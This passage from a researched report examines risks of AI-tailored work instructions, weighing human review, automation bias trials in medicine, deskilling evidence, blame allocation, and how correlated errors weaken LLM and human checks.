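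It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from tailoring. In the cold-water trial, the most common uncorrected error was reading a controller's target setting as the actual level in the tank. The software prevented this by making operators scan a barcode on the tank itself. In the tank trial, many of the errors on paper were in calculating a volume, and the software did the calculation. Some people had used the formula for the wrong instrument, and showing only the relevant formula might also have prevented that. No trial compared a tailored version with an untailored one that had the same barcodes and calculator.

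The most common error in the tank trial was failing to confirm the right component before acting, which happened 26 times with paper and 25 times with the software. The designers expected people to scan the barcode and then act, but they had left the text of each step visible so that people could look ahead. Many participants read the instruction, carried it out, and scanned the barcode afterwards because the software wouldn't move on without it. This departure from the written procedure appeared within twenty minutes, while two observers were watching.

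Workers liked the software, and everyone in the breaker and cold-water trials preferred to see only the relevant steps. Operators at Catawba, who used it on real compressor tests between April and June 2014, rated it 9.67 out of 10 for usability and reported that it had caused no errors. These were workers' opinions, and the researchers had deliberately picked a procedure for the Catawba tests that involved no safety-related equipment. In a separate usability session in 2013, many participants found it hard to review their actions because the software had hidden some of the information. Oxstrand and colleagues accepted that workers need access to all the information in case the software has taken them down the wrong path.

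None of these trials adjusted the steps to a worker's experience, but the cold-water trial suggests that doing so could be dangerous. The participants had been in their jobs for ten years on average and had all been trained on the controller that so many misread, but most were unfamiliar with it because they had rarely or never used it since. Software that measured experience by years of service would have classed them as experts and might have hidden the explanation they needed. Familiarity with the particular equipment is a better guide, and putting an explanation behind a button is safer than deleting it.

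### Different texts with the same mistake

Suppose one AI model writes pump instructions for twenty ships. One crew gets a short checklist, another gets full paragraphs with photographs, and a third gets a translation. The model has wrongly assumed that all these pumps have a non-return valve in the discharge pipe, so none of the instructions tell the crew to shut the discharge valve. A reviewer who compared three of these different documents might take their agreement about the valves as confirmation that the instructions were correct.

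This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several systems, sites or safeguards at once. The average number of faults understates how bad such a failure can be. Suppose each of twenty ships has its own text, and each text has a 1% chance of leaving out the valve. If twenty people write the texts independently, the expected number of faulty texts is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the chance that all twenty are faulty is 0.01^20, or effectively zero. If the omission comes entirely from a shared model, the expected number is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that every ship has a faulty text. Real cases fall between these extremes. Buying models from different companies would help only partly, because different models made some of the same mistakes in the cockpit tests.

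A standard procedure can also spread an error, because a mistake in revision 4 reaches every ship that uses that revision. But those ships all have the same text, so if one crew finds the error, the fleet can withdraw the document by its number. Tailored texts have no shared wording to search for. To recall them, the organisation would need a record of the approved source and its revision, the model version, the tailoring rules, the facts supplied about the worker and equipment, and the exact text shown on screen.

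Ordinary digital procedures already have part of this problem. Ulrich and colleagues point out that a writer may reuse one block of steps in many procedures, so someone has to know which procedures a change to the block will affect. A change to the branching logic can also alter what workers do while leaving the displayed words almost the same, and a reviewer who compares only the words will miss it. With an LLM, a model update can also change what workers do, even if nobody has edited the procedure.

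Sharing software can also remove a safeguard. In INL's tank trial, a second person checked the volume calculation on paper. The software made this check unnecessary, which Oxstrand and colleagues counted as a gain in efficiency. But if the software's formula were wrong, every operator at every site would get the same wrong volume, and no colleague would be checking it by hand. The researchers noted that peer checks in a real plant are weaker than the one in the trial, where the checker knew the answer and was looking for the error.

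### Tailoring within approved bounds

One compromise is to let software choose only among variations that someone has approved. On the pump job, it could offer checked translations, photographs of this ship's own pump, and explanations that expand on request. It could also open the right procedure after the worker enters whether the pump is motor-driven or steam-driven. It couldn't alter a limit, a warning or a hold point, and it could reorder steps only where an engineer had marked them as doable in any order.

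Oxstrand and colleagues describe a similar design for nuclear plants. Workers can see every step but can act only on the current one, and they need a supervisor's approval to work out of order or to revise an earlier decision that could affect equipment. Drug manufacturing has a much older precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computerized Drug Processing*, first issued in 1982, called for validation of the program that controls the steps of a process, and for a record of the initial step, any branching steps and the final step.

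Reviewers can validate the program itself if it has few enough possible outputs to examine. A procedure with *n* independent yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ versions, so ten choices give 1,024. Five walkdowns of each version, as at Catawba, would total 5,120. Reviewers can avoid most of this work by checking the choices separately, but only where they don't affect one another. The choice of language shouldn't affect the choice of photograph, but hiding one step can make it unsafe to reorder two others. An LLM that writes freely has far too many possible outputs to list, so an organization has to either check each text before use or accept using it unchecked.

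The bounds require a lot of staff time. Ulrich and colleagues expect that making work smoother for operators will add to the workload of the people who write and manage procedures, and a nuclear utility may have tens of thousands of procedures to convert. *Implementing computer based procedures thinking outside the paper*, another INL paper, advises utilities to review, update and standardise the contents before they start. This extra work is hard to reconcile with the financial case for AI. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimated that AI could save 99.1% of the cost of planning maintenance. That would leave about $70,000 a year per reactor for everything people still do in that phase, which wouldn't pay for many walkdowns.

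The compromise also gives up some of the benefits of tailoring. If the AI learns of the bypass line from a newer drawing, it can't add a step to shut the bypass valve, because nobody has approved one. On its own, it can only warn the crew that revision 4 doesn't match the pipework and tell them to stop. It could also draft the missing step for the chief engineer, who would trace the pipes, correct the draft and sign it as revision 5. The pump would stay shut down until then, which would matter most in an emergency or far from anyone with the authority to sign.

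## Whether a human decision makes AI guidance safe

If nobody has checked a tailored instruction before it reaches the worker, the worker has to check it. Agencies and vendors often argue that this makes the tool safe, because it only advises and a person decides. The Federal Aviation Administration describes SMART this way, and the Department of Veterans Affairs relies on clinicians to check what its chatbots write.

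The argument treats the worker as a safeguard, like the lock on the pump's circuit breaker. It has five premises:

1. The worker can see what is needed to judge the advice.
2. The worker has time to judge it.
3. The worker could do the task without the AI.
4. The worker is free to refuse the advice.
5. The worker actually judges the advice instead of just accepting it.

All of these hold to some degree in most workplaces, so it helps to compare how much wrong advice a person stops with how much good advice they reject. Suppose an AI gives a ship's crew 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are wrong. If the crew catches half of the wrong ones, it still carries out 25. If it also rejects 50 of the 950 right ones and makes a mistake of its own in half of those cases, it adds another 25 errors.

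### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Complacency is the related tendency to check less because the machine is usually right. Suppose a tablet tells an engineer that a pump casing has no pressure in it. If she looks at the gauge, sees 0.4 bar and decides that the gauge must be sticking, she shows automation bias. If she doesn't look at the gauge because the tablet has been right all year, she is complacent. The opposite fault is disuse, which means ignoring good advice.

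Psychologists studied these faults long before LLMs existed. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarizes their review as finding that both complacency and automation bias come from the way people divide their attention, and that people are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to do. This means that conscientious workers are vulnerable too. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review, mainly of software that advises clinicians, which documented that over-reliance can lead people to adopt wrong judgements.

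Those reviews predate today's chatbots. LLMs could make the problem worse because they explain their advice fluently, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* identifies as a reason people find the advice more credible.

### What the worker can see, and when

A crew standing at the pump can notice things the AI can't. They can read the number plate, trace the bypass line and feel that the casing is still hot. This is the best reason for keeping a person in charge, and it applies much less to a planner ashore who approves a work package from the same drawings the AI used.

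Workers are less able to spot a missing warning or a plausible but wrong limit in the text itself. A tool's explanation of its reasoning can be as misleading as its advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of LLMs as a second opinion for medical teams, summarises two experiments on this. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses of written cases less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

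Advice also has to arrive before the worker has acted on another plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran into this problem. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to flag possible mistakes in the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to take that back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record. It also had to coach some clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because their patients were collecting medicines before the tool had checked their prescriptions.

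Penda solved these problems, so defenders can fairly say that timing depends on design. But judging advice properly still takes time. In a 2025 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. An agency that buys an AI tool to save hours has to decide how many of those hours staff should spend checking its advice.

### Do people catch wrong advice?

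*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which researchers in Pakistan tested this directly in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

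Three physicians who didn't know which group was which then marked the answers. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the flawed advice reduced accuracy only on the three altered cases, these two averages imply that physicians got about 62% of those cases right. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

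The researchers conclude that wrong advice harmed performance through automation bias. Their design can't fully show this, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the group with altered advice missed out on correct answers, and separating that effect from harm would require a third group working without AI. The trial was also small, and half of the altered group's advice was wrong, a much higher share than a usable tool would produce. If errors were rarer, the average loss would be smaller, but physicians would also have less reason to doubt any particular answer.

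Less experienced people may do no better. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to spot wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

Defenders can point to trials in which wrong advice did very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without an AI's proposed answer. In 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), they became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

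Those percentages are low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It displayed an incorrect answer in 120 observations. If all 12 cases of harm came from these, as the definition suggests, one wrong answer in ten misled a pathologist. Some of the other 108 may have been cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The trial is good evidence for this AI when used by these specialists. If people stop up to 90% of an AI's wrong answers from causing harm, they are a useful safeguard, but that would still be a poor reason to release a tool that makes frequent mistakes.

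### What people gain from good advice

A worker who resists bad advice may also resist good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. When physicians made the decisions, they lost much of the benefit, perhaps because they distrusted the model or prompted it less skilfully than the researchers did.

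Later trials are more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, though again physicians and AI together weren't clearly better than AI alone. These results come from written cases, where the AI had all the relevant facts. With a real patient or a modified ship, the person has more chance to contribute something the AI lacks.

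In the largest test in real clinics, Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult between January and April 2025. The tool shows a green mark when it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

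Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. The panel judged only written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records, so some of the improvement could be better notes about the same care.

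A second trial, by a largely different team, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

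Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is consistent with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. But expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, and independent review linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool.

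Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Detecting modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, now an old model, and Penda already audited its clinicians closely, so the benefit could be larger with a better model or in a clinic with less oversight. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI advice can improve decisions, but not yet that it helps more patients recover.

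The second trial also measured disuse. Clinicians in this trial ignored good advice far more often than the tool gave bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

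### Whether the worker could manage alone

A person who can't do a task can still catch some mistakes in it, such as steps in an obviously wrong order, but probably not a limit that is wrong but plausible. If nobody qualified is available, defenders of AI guidance can also say that it should be compared with having no help at all. That is a reason to have the tool, but defenders who rely on it are no longer claiming that the worker makes the tool safe.

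Relying on AI could also weaken the skills that the safeguard depends on. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose skills they had, from never-skilling, in which learners don't develop them, and mis-skilling, in which the AI's errors teach people to do the wrong thing.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months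 after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop may have other causes, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that some differences probably remained. Zhou also points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which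 strongly affects what they find.

Another figure in the study is hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, a lower rate than before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. If they had lost only some of their unaided skill, the AI should have at least made up for the loss. Either the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI's help.

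A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI. It followed one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them done with AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team. It also says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right in the usual sense, since all 19 were veterans.

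The benefits of AI while it is switched on are better established. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied US veterans' hospitals. Their study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026). Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't. The study didn't follow patients to see how many developed cancer.

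At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the first study. Clinicians may have learned from the tool and become better at their work, or they may have learned what to write to keep the alert from appearing.

The evidence for deskilling is therefore suggestive but weak. Deskilling would matter most where people lose the AI and still have to do the job, as the Army expects to happen to units cut off on remote islands. An Army medical technician who had always followed a tablet would then have to treat patients without it, with no practice at doing so.

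### Freedom to refuse

Penda's clinicians were free to overrule AI Consult, and often did, but they could face pressure for doing so. During the first study, Penda tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with a red alert unresolved and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Coaches contacted those who did so often. Penda had good reason to do this, because in the first month clinicians who could see the alerts had resolved the problems the AI flagged only slightly more often than clinicians whose alerts were hidden.

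The same pressure would also push people to follow bad advice. In the second trial, experts judged 4.2% of the red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who rightly rejects such advice leaves the alert red and does worse in the ranking. Counting only unjustified refusals would avoid this, but someone would have to review the cases.

Legal protection for refusing a task is narrow. US rules protect a civilian federal employee who refuses only if the employee reasonably believes that the task poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and that there is no time to report the hazard through normal channels. Doubts about a pressure limit may not meet that test, because the crew can leave the pump off and ask. For soldiers and sailors the manual is an order, so refusing to follow the version on a tablet could mean disobeying the manual.

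Workers also need to know in advance which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller while the other followed an automated warning. On the pump job, refusing would be simpler if the rules let anyone stop the work and required the chief engineer's signature to continue past a disputed step. Delay often does little harm on a ship, but a clinician who declines advice about a collapsing patient still has to act at once.

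### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when an explanation came first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians benefited whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less when the advice is good.

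In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) proposes a theory of why engineers are worse at finding hazards when they see an AI's list first. In this theory, the list narrows what an engineer thinks of, draws effort into checking it, and makes the engineer doubt any hazard it leaves out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for review. Siddique multiplies these four effects, so if each one leaves an engineer with 80% of the ability that remained, the engineer keeps 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original ability.

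As an invented example, suppose an engineer working alone finds 80% of the hazards and an AI finds 70%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94%. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and suffers all four effects, her own share drops to about 33%, and together they find 1 − (0.67 × 0.3), or about 80%, no more than she finds alone. Siddique presents no experiment that measures the size of these effects, so the theory is a reason to test the order of work but can't be used to forecast how much it matters.

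Before reading the AI's pump procedure, a crew could name the energy sources and point to every valve that needs shutting, then compare its list with the instructions. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't require the crew to write its own procedure. It would give the crew a chance to find the bypass line, but it wouldn't help a worker who doesn't know which valves matter.

Showing the source page beside the AI's answer helps a worker notice when the AI has invented a limit or left out a warning, but not when the page itself is out of date. A worker in a hurry may also see a genuine citation and assume the answer is correct without opening the source.

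Training is the easiest remedy for agencies to introduce. The 20-hour course in the trial in Pakistan didn't fully protect the physicians. But every participant had taken it, so the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a warning signal. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

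This is the most promising result for any of the remedies, but one small trial isn't conclusive. The researchers had planted the errors, which may be easier for other LLMs to detect than the mistakes LLMs tend to share. If all the models wrongly indicated that these pumps have a non-return valve, the light would be green and the crew would have one more reason to trust a wrong instruction.

Support for lighter workloads is more indirect. It rests mainly on Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that people skip checks when they are overloaded. Lighter workloads are also hard to provide, because agencies want these tools partly because they are short of staff. If a manager responds to a faster tool by assigning more jobs, workers lose the time they need to check its guidance.

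Regular practice without the AI seems a sensible way to preserve skill, but it may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If the decline was real deskilling, that much practice didn't prevent it.

### Who answers for the harm

When a worker follows wrong advice and someone gets hurt, people tend to ask why the worker didn't check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, people focused on the operators'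 mistakes even though the system's design had limited what the operators understood and could control.

Case studies can show that misplaced blame happens, but not how common it is. A reasonable argument for holding workers responsible is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. That argument applies to an engineer who had time to read the gauge and chose not to. It applies less well to faults of attention that affect trained and careful people, and accountability can't make anybody notice a fact that was never on the screen.

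If a clinician in a US veterans' hospital harms a patient through negligence at work, the patient generally claims against the government rather than the clinician, under the Federal Tort Claims Act. A court then asks whether the clinician took reasonable care. Neither following an AI's recommendation nor rejecting one that later proves right settles that question. But as a tool becomes part of normal practice, lawyers may find it easier to argue that a careful clinician would have consulted it.

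Civilian shipyard workers injured on the job receive compensation without having to prove fault, and service members generally can't sue the government for service-related injuries. Workers in these agencies will therefore rarely pay damages for trusting an AI, though they could still lose a licence, a promotion or a job.

The outcome of a claim against the toolmaker is harder to predict. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product for liability, and a maker can argue that a qualified user was supposed to make the decision. A contractor that built a tool to the government's detailed specifications may have a further defence. Vendors therefore have a legal reason as well as a safety reason to say that a person decides. In Europe, by contrast, a directive that member states must apply from December 2026 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

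Records can also shift blame towards workers who refuse advice. Software can easily log every refusal, as Penda's did with unresolved red alerts, but an acceptance may leave no sign of whether the worker thought about it. A worker who refuses good advice then looks reckless, while one who accepts bad advice looks unlucky or inattentive. This makes accepting safer for the worker, even when it isn't safer for the patient or the crew.

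It makes more sense to assign responsibility to whoever had control. If the pump crew had time to read the gauge and skipped it, the crew should answer for that. If the yard never recorded the bypass line, the yard is at fault. If the AI dropped the scald warning and the crew had never seen the original, the maker and the agency that released the tool bear more responsibility than the crew. An investigator could tell these cases apart only with a record of what was on the screen, how long the crew had to read it, and who had the authority to stop the job.

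## How wrong instructions are detected

An organisation can catch a wrong instruction before issuing it, while staff are following it, or after the job. Early detection is safest, but some mistakes only become visible when staff reach the equipment. Most organisations therefore use several checks, which give less protection the more often they miss the same errors.

### Before the instruction is issued

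The simplest check is to run a text-comparison program that marks every word that differs between the AI's text and the approved procedure. On the pump job, it would show a cooling limit of 60 °C instead of 40 °C, a missing scald warning, or a drain step moved ahead of the valve steps. If the AI has reworded the whole procedure, nearly every line differs and someone has to decide which differences matter. The comparison can't reveal the missing bypass line, and it detects a procedure for the wrong pump only if the program identifies the pump independently, for instance from a scan of the number plate.

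The text that an instruction is compared against can itself contain mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two collections against transcripts of the medical consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A signed procedure gets more scrutiny than a note and should contain far fewer errors, but a comparison will treat any error in it as correct.

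Fixed rules check an instruction against limits that people have written into software. A rule can reject a drug dose above the maximum for the patient's weight, a casing temperature above 40 °C, or a drain step that comes before the valve steps. Rules can also catch omissions that someone anticipated, for example by requiring the scald warning directly before the step that loosens the bolts. They miss anything that nobody wrote a rule for, and they can't flag a normal dose of a drug if the patient's allergy to it isn't on record. They raise false alarms when a specialist deliberately exceeds the usual maximum, or when the software misreads 104 °F (40 °C) as 104 °C.

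An expert reviewer can catch errors that no document reveals. A chief engineer who remembers the yard fitting the bypass line would see that step 4 is incomplete. But experts are slow and their attention fades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, states in its guidance that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Reading procedures is a different task, but a reviewer with a hundred nearly identical AI drafts to approve may tire in a similar way.

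People also tend to read what they expect to see. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the nuclear regulator, includes a classroom exercise with the phrase "Paris in the the spring", whose repeated word is easy to overlook. Similarly, an expert who knows a pump well could fill in a missing warning from memory without noticing that it isn't on the page.

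### AI systems as checkers

Because expert time is scarce, a second LLM often checks AI-written medical notes. It reads the consultation transcript and the draft note, then flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such checkers notice omissions, using 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note in each pair lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. They counted how often a checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

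Eight checker designs scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. When shown one note at a time, as in real use, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the request, taking votes and automatically tuning the prompt did not produce usable detection.

This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the checker to examine. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. A version that checked the facts separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A version that did everything in a single request flagged 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

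Both versions failed to detect that a fact was missing from its original place when the note repeated it elsewhere. On the pump job, they might pass a text that had moved the scald warning from step 8 to the introduction, even though a crew who read it there would be less likely to remember it when they reached the bolts.

An AI checker can miss deletions even when it has the original document. In an earlier test that Fox and colleagues describe, models compared an original text with an edited version. They detected insertions well, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Ordinary software is therefore a better choice for word-for-word comparison. People may also be better than models at noticing omissions, since physicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors.

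Improving the AI that writes the instructions could make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Checkers rejected wrong answers from weak models more easily than those from strong models, apparently because the weak models' answers more often contained visible faults such as contradictions. An agency that upgrades its model should see fewer errors, but it can't assume its checker will catch the same share of them.

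Another approach is to estimate the model's uncertainty and send doubtful instructions to a person. Software can ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. This would expose many inconsistent errors, like those in the cockpit tests, but not a mistake that the model makes every time, such as assuming that every pump has a non-return valve. It also produces false alarms when correct answers differ, for example in the order of two interchangeable steps.

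Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, that doubts can disappear as a weakly supported draft becomes a polished document, and that citing a source can make a claim seem credible even when the source doesn't support it. They recommend that systems show the exact passages used, their dates and any conflicts between sources, and that they decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Showing the passage wouldn't reveal that a step in the procedure was given at the wrong time, which often happened in the flowchart tests.

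### Why two checks are weaker than they look

Suppose two checkers examine every instruction, and each misses one wrong instruction in ten. The two rates can be multiplied only if the checks are independent, in which case one wrong instruction in a hundred gets past both. Checks are dependent to the degree that one is more likely to miss an error because another has missed it.

The nuclear industry has a long-established method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), for calculating how often a second check misses errors that the first check missed. A 1980 NRC draft of the THERP handbook described complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual". The method uses five levels of dependence, each with a formula for calculating this rate from the second check's ordinary miss rate, *N*.

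The table applies these formulas to an invented example of 1,000 wrong instructions, in which each check on its own would miss 10% (*N* = 0.1). The first check therefore lets 100 through.

| Dependence | Second check's miss rate after a first miss | Value if *N* = 0.1 | Wrong instructions that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 14 or 15 |
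| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 23 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. The value of *a* is 0 for independent checks; 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 for the three middle levels; and 1 for complete dependence.

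Improving the second check helps little when dependence is high. Halving its ordinary miss rate from 10% to 5% reduces the number of wrong instructions that get through from 55 to 52 or 53. Keeping the miss rate at 10% but lowering dependence from high to low reduces it to 14 or 15. An organisation usually gains more from a different kind of check than from repeating the same one more carefully.

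These numbers are only rough. Analysts have used the middle values of *a* for over four decades, but Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them. Their own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and none covers a worker and a separate checker. In 2021 the NRC issued a newer model that accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

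The handbook uses a tax return to explain what causes dependence. A person who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time lowers it. Waiting a day makes the two additions essentially independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous tax rule the same way again. A tax firm that receives a false but believable record of expenses cannot find the error. Revision 4 is like that record, because every reviewer who compares the AI's text with it will miss the bypass line.

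Leading AI models seem to make many of the same mistakes when they check the same work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

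If two checks each miss a share *N* of errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss an error is *N*² + *ρN*(1 − *N*). Dividing by *N* gives the probability that the second check misses an error the first missed, *N* + *ρ*(1 − *N*), which is the THERP formula with *ρ* in place of *a*. A correlation of 0.56 is therefore slightly worse than THERP's high dependence.

Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as *n* judges with correlation *ρ*, using the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. These judges chose the better of two answers, so the numbers may not apply to finding a fault in a pump procedure.

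Buying the checker from another company may not help. In this experiment, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models in general. Even a different type of AI may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the LLMs it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another kind of AI judge.

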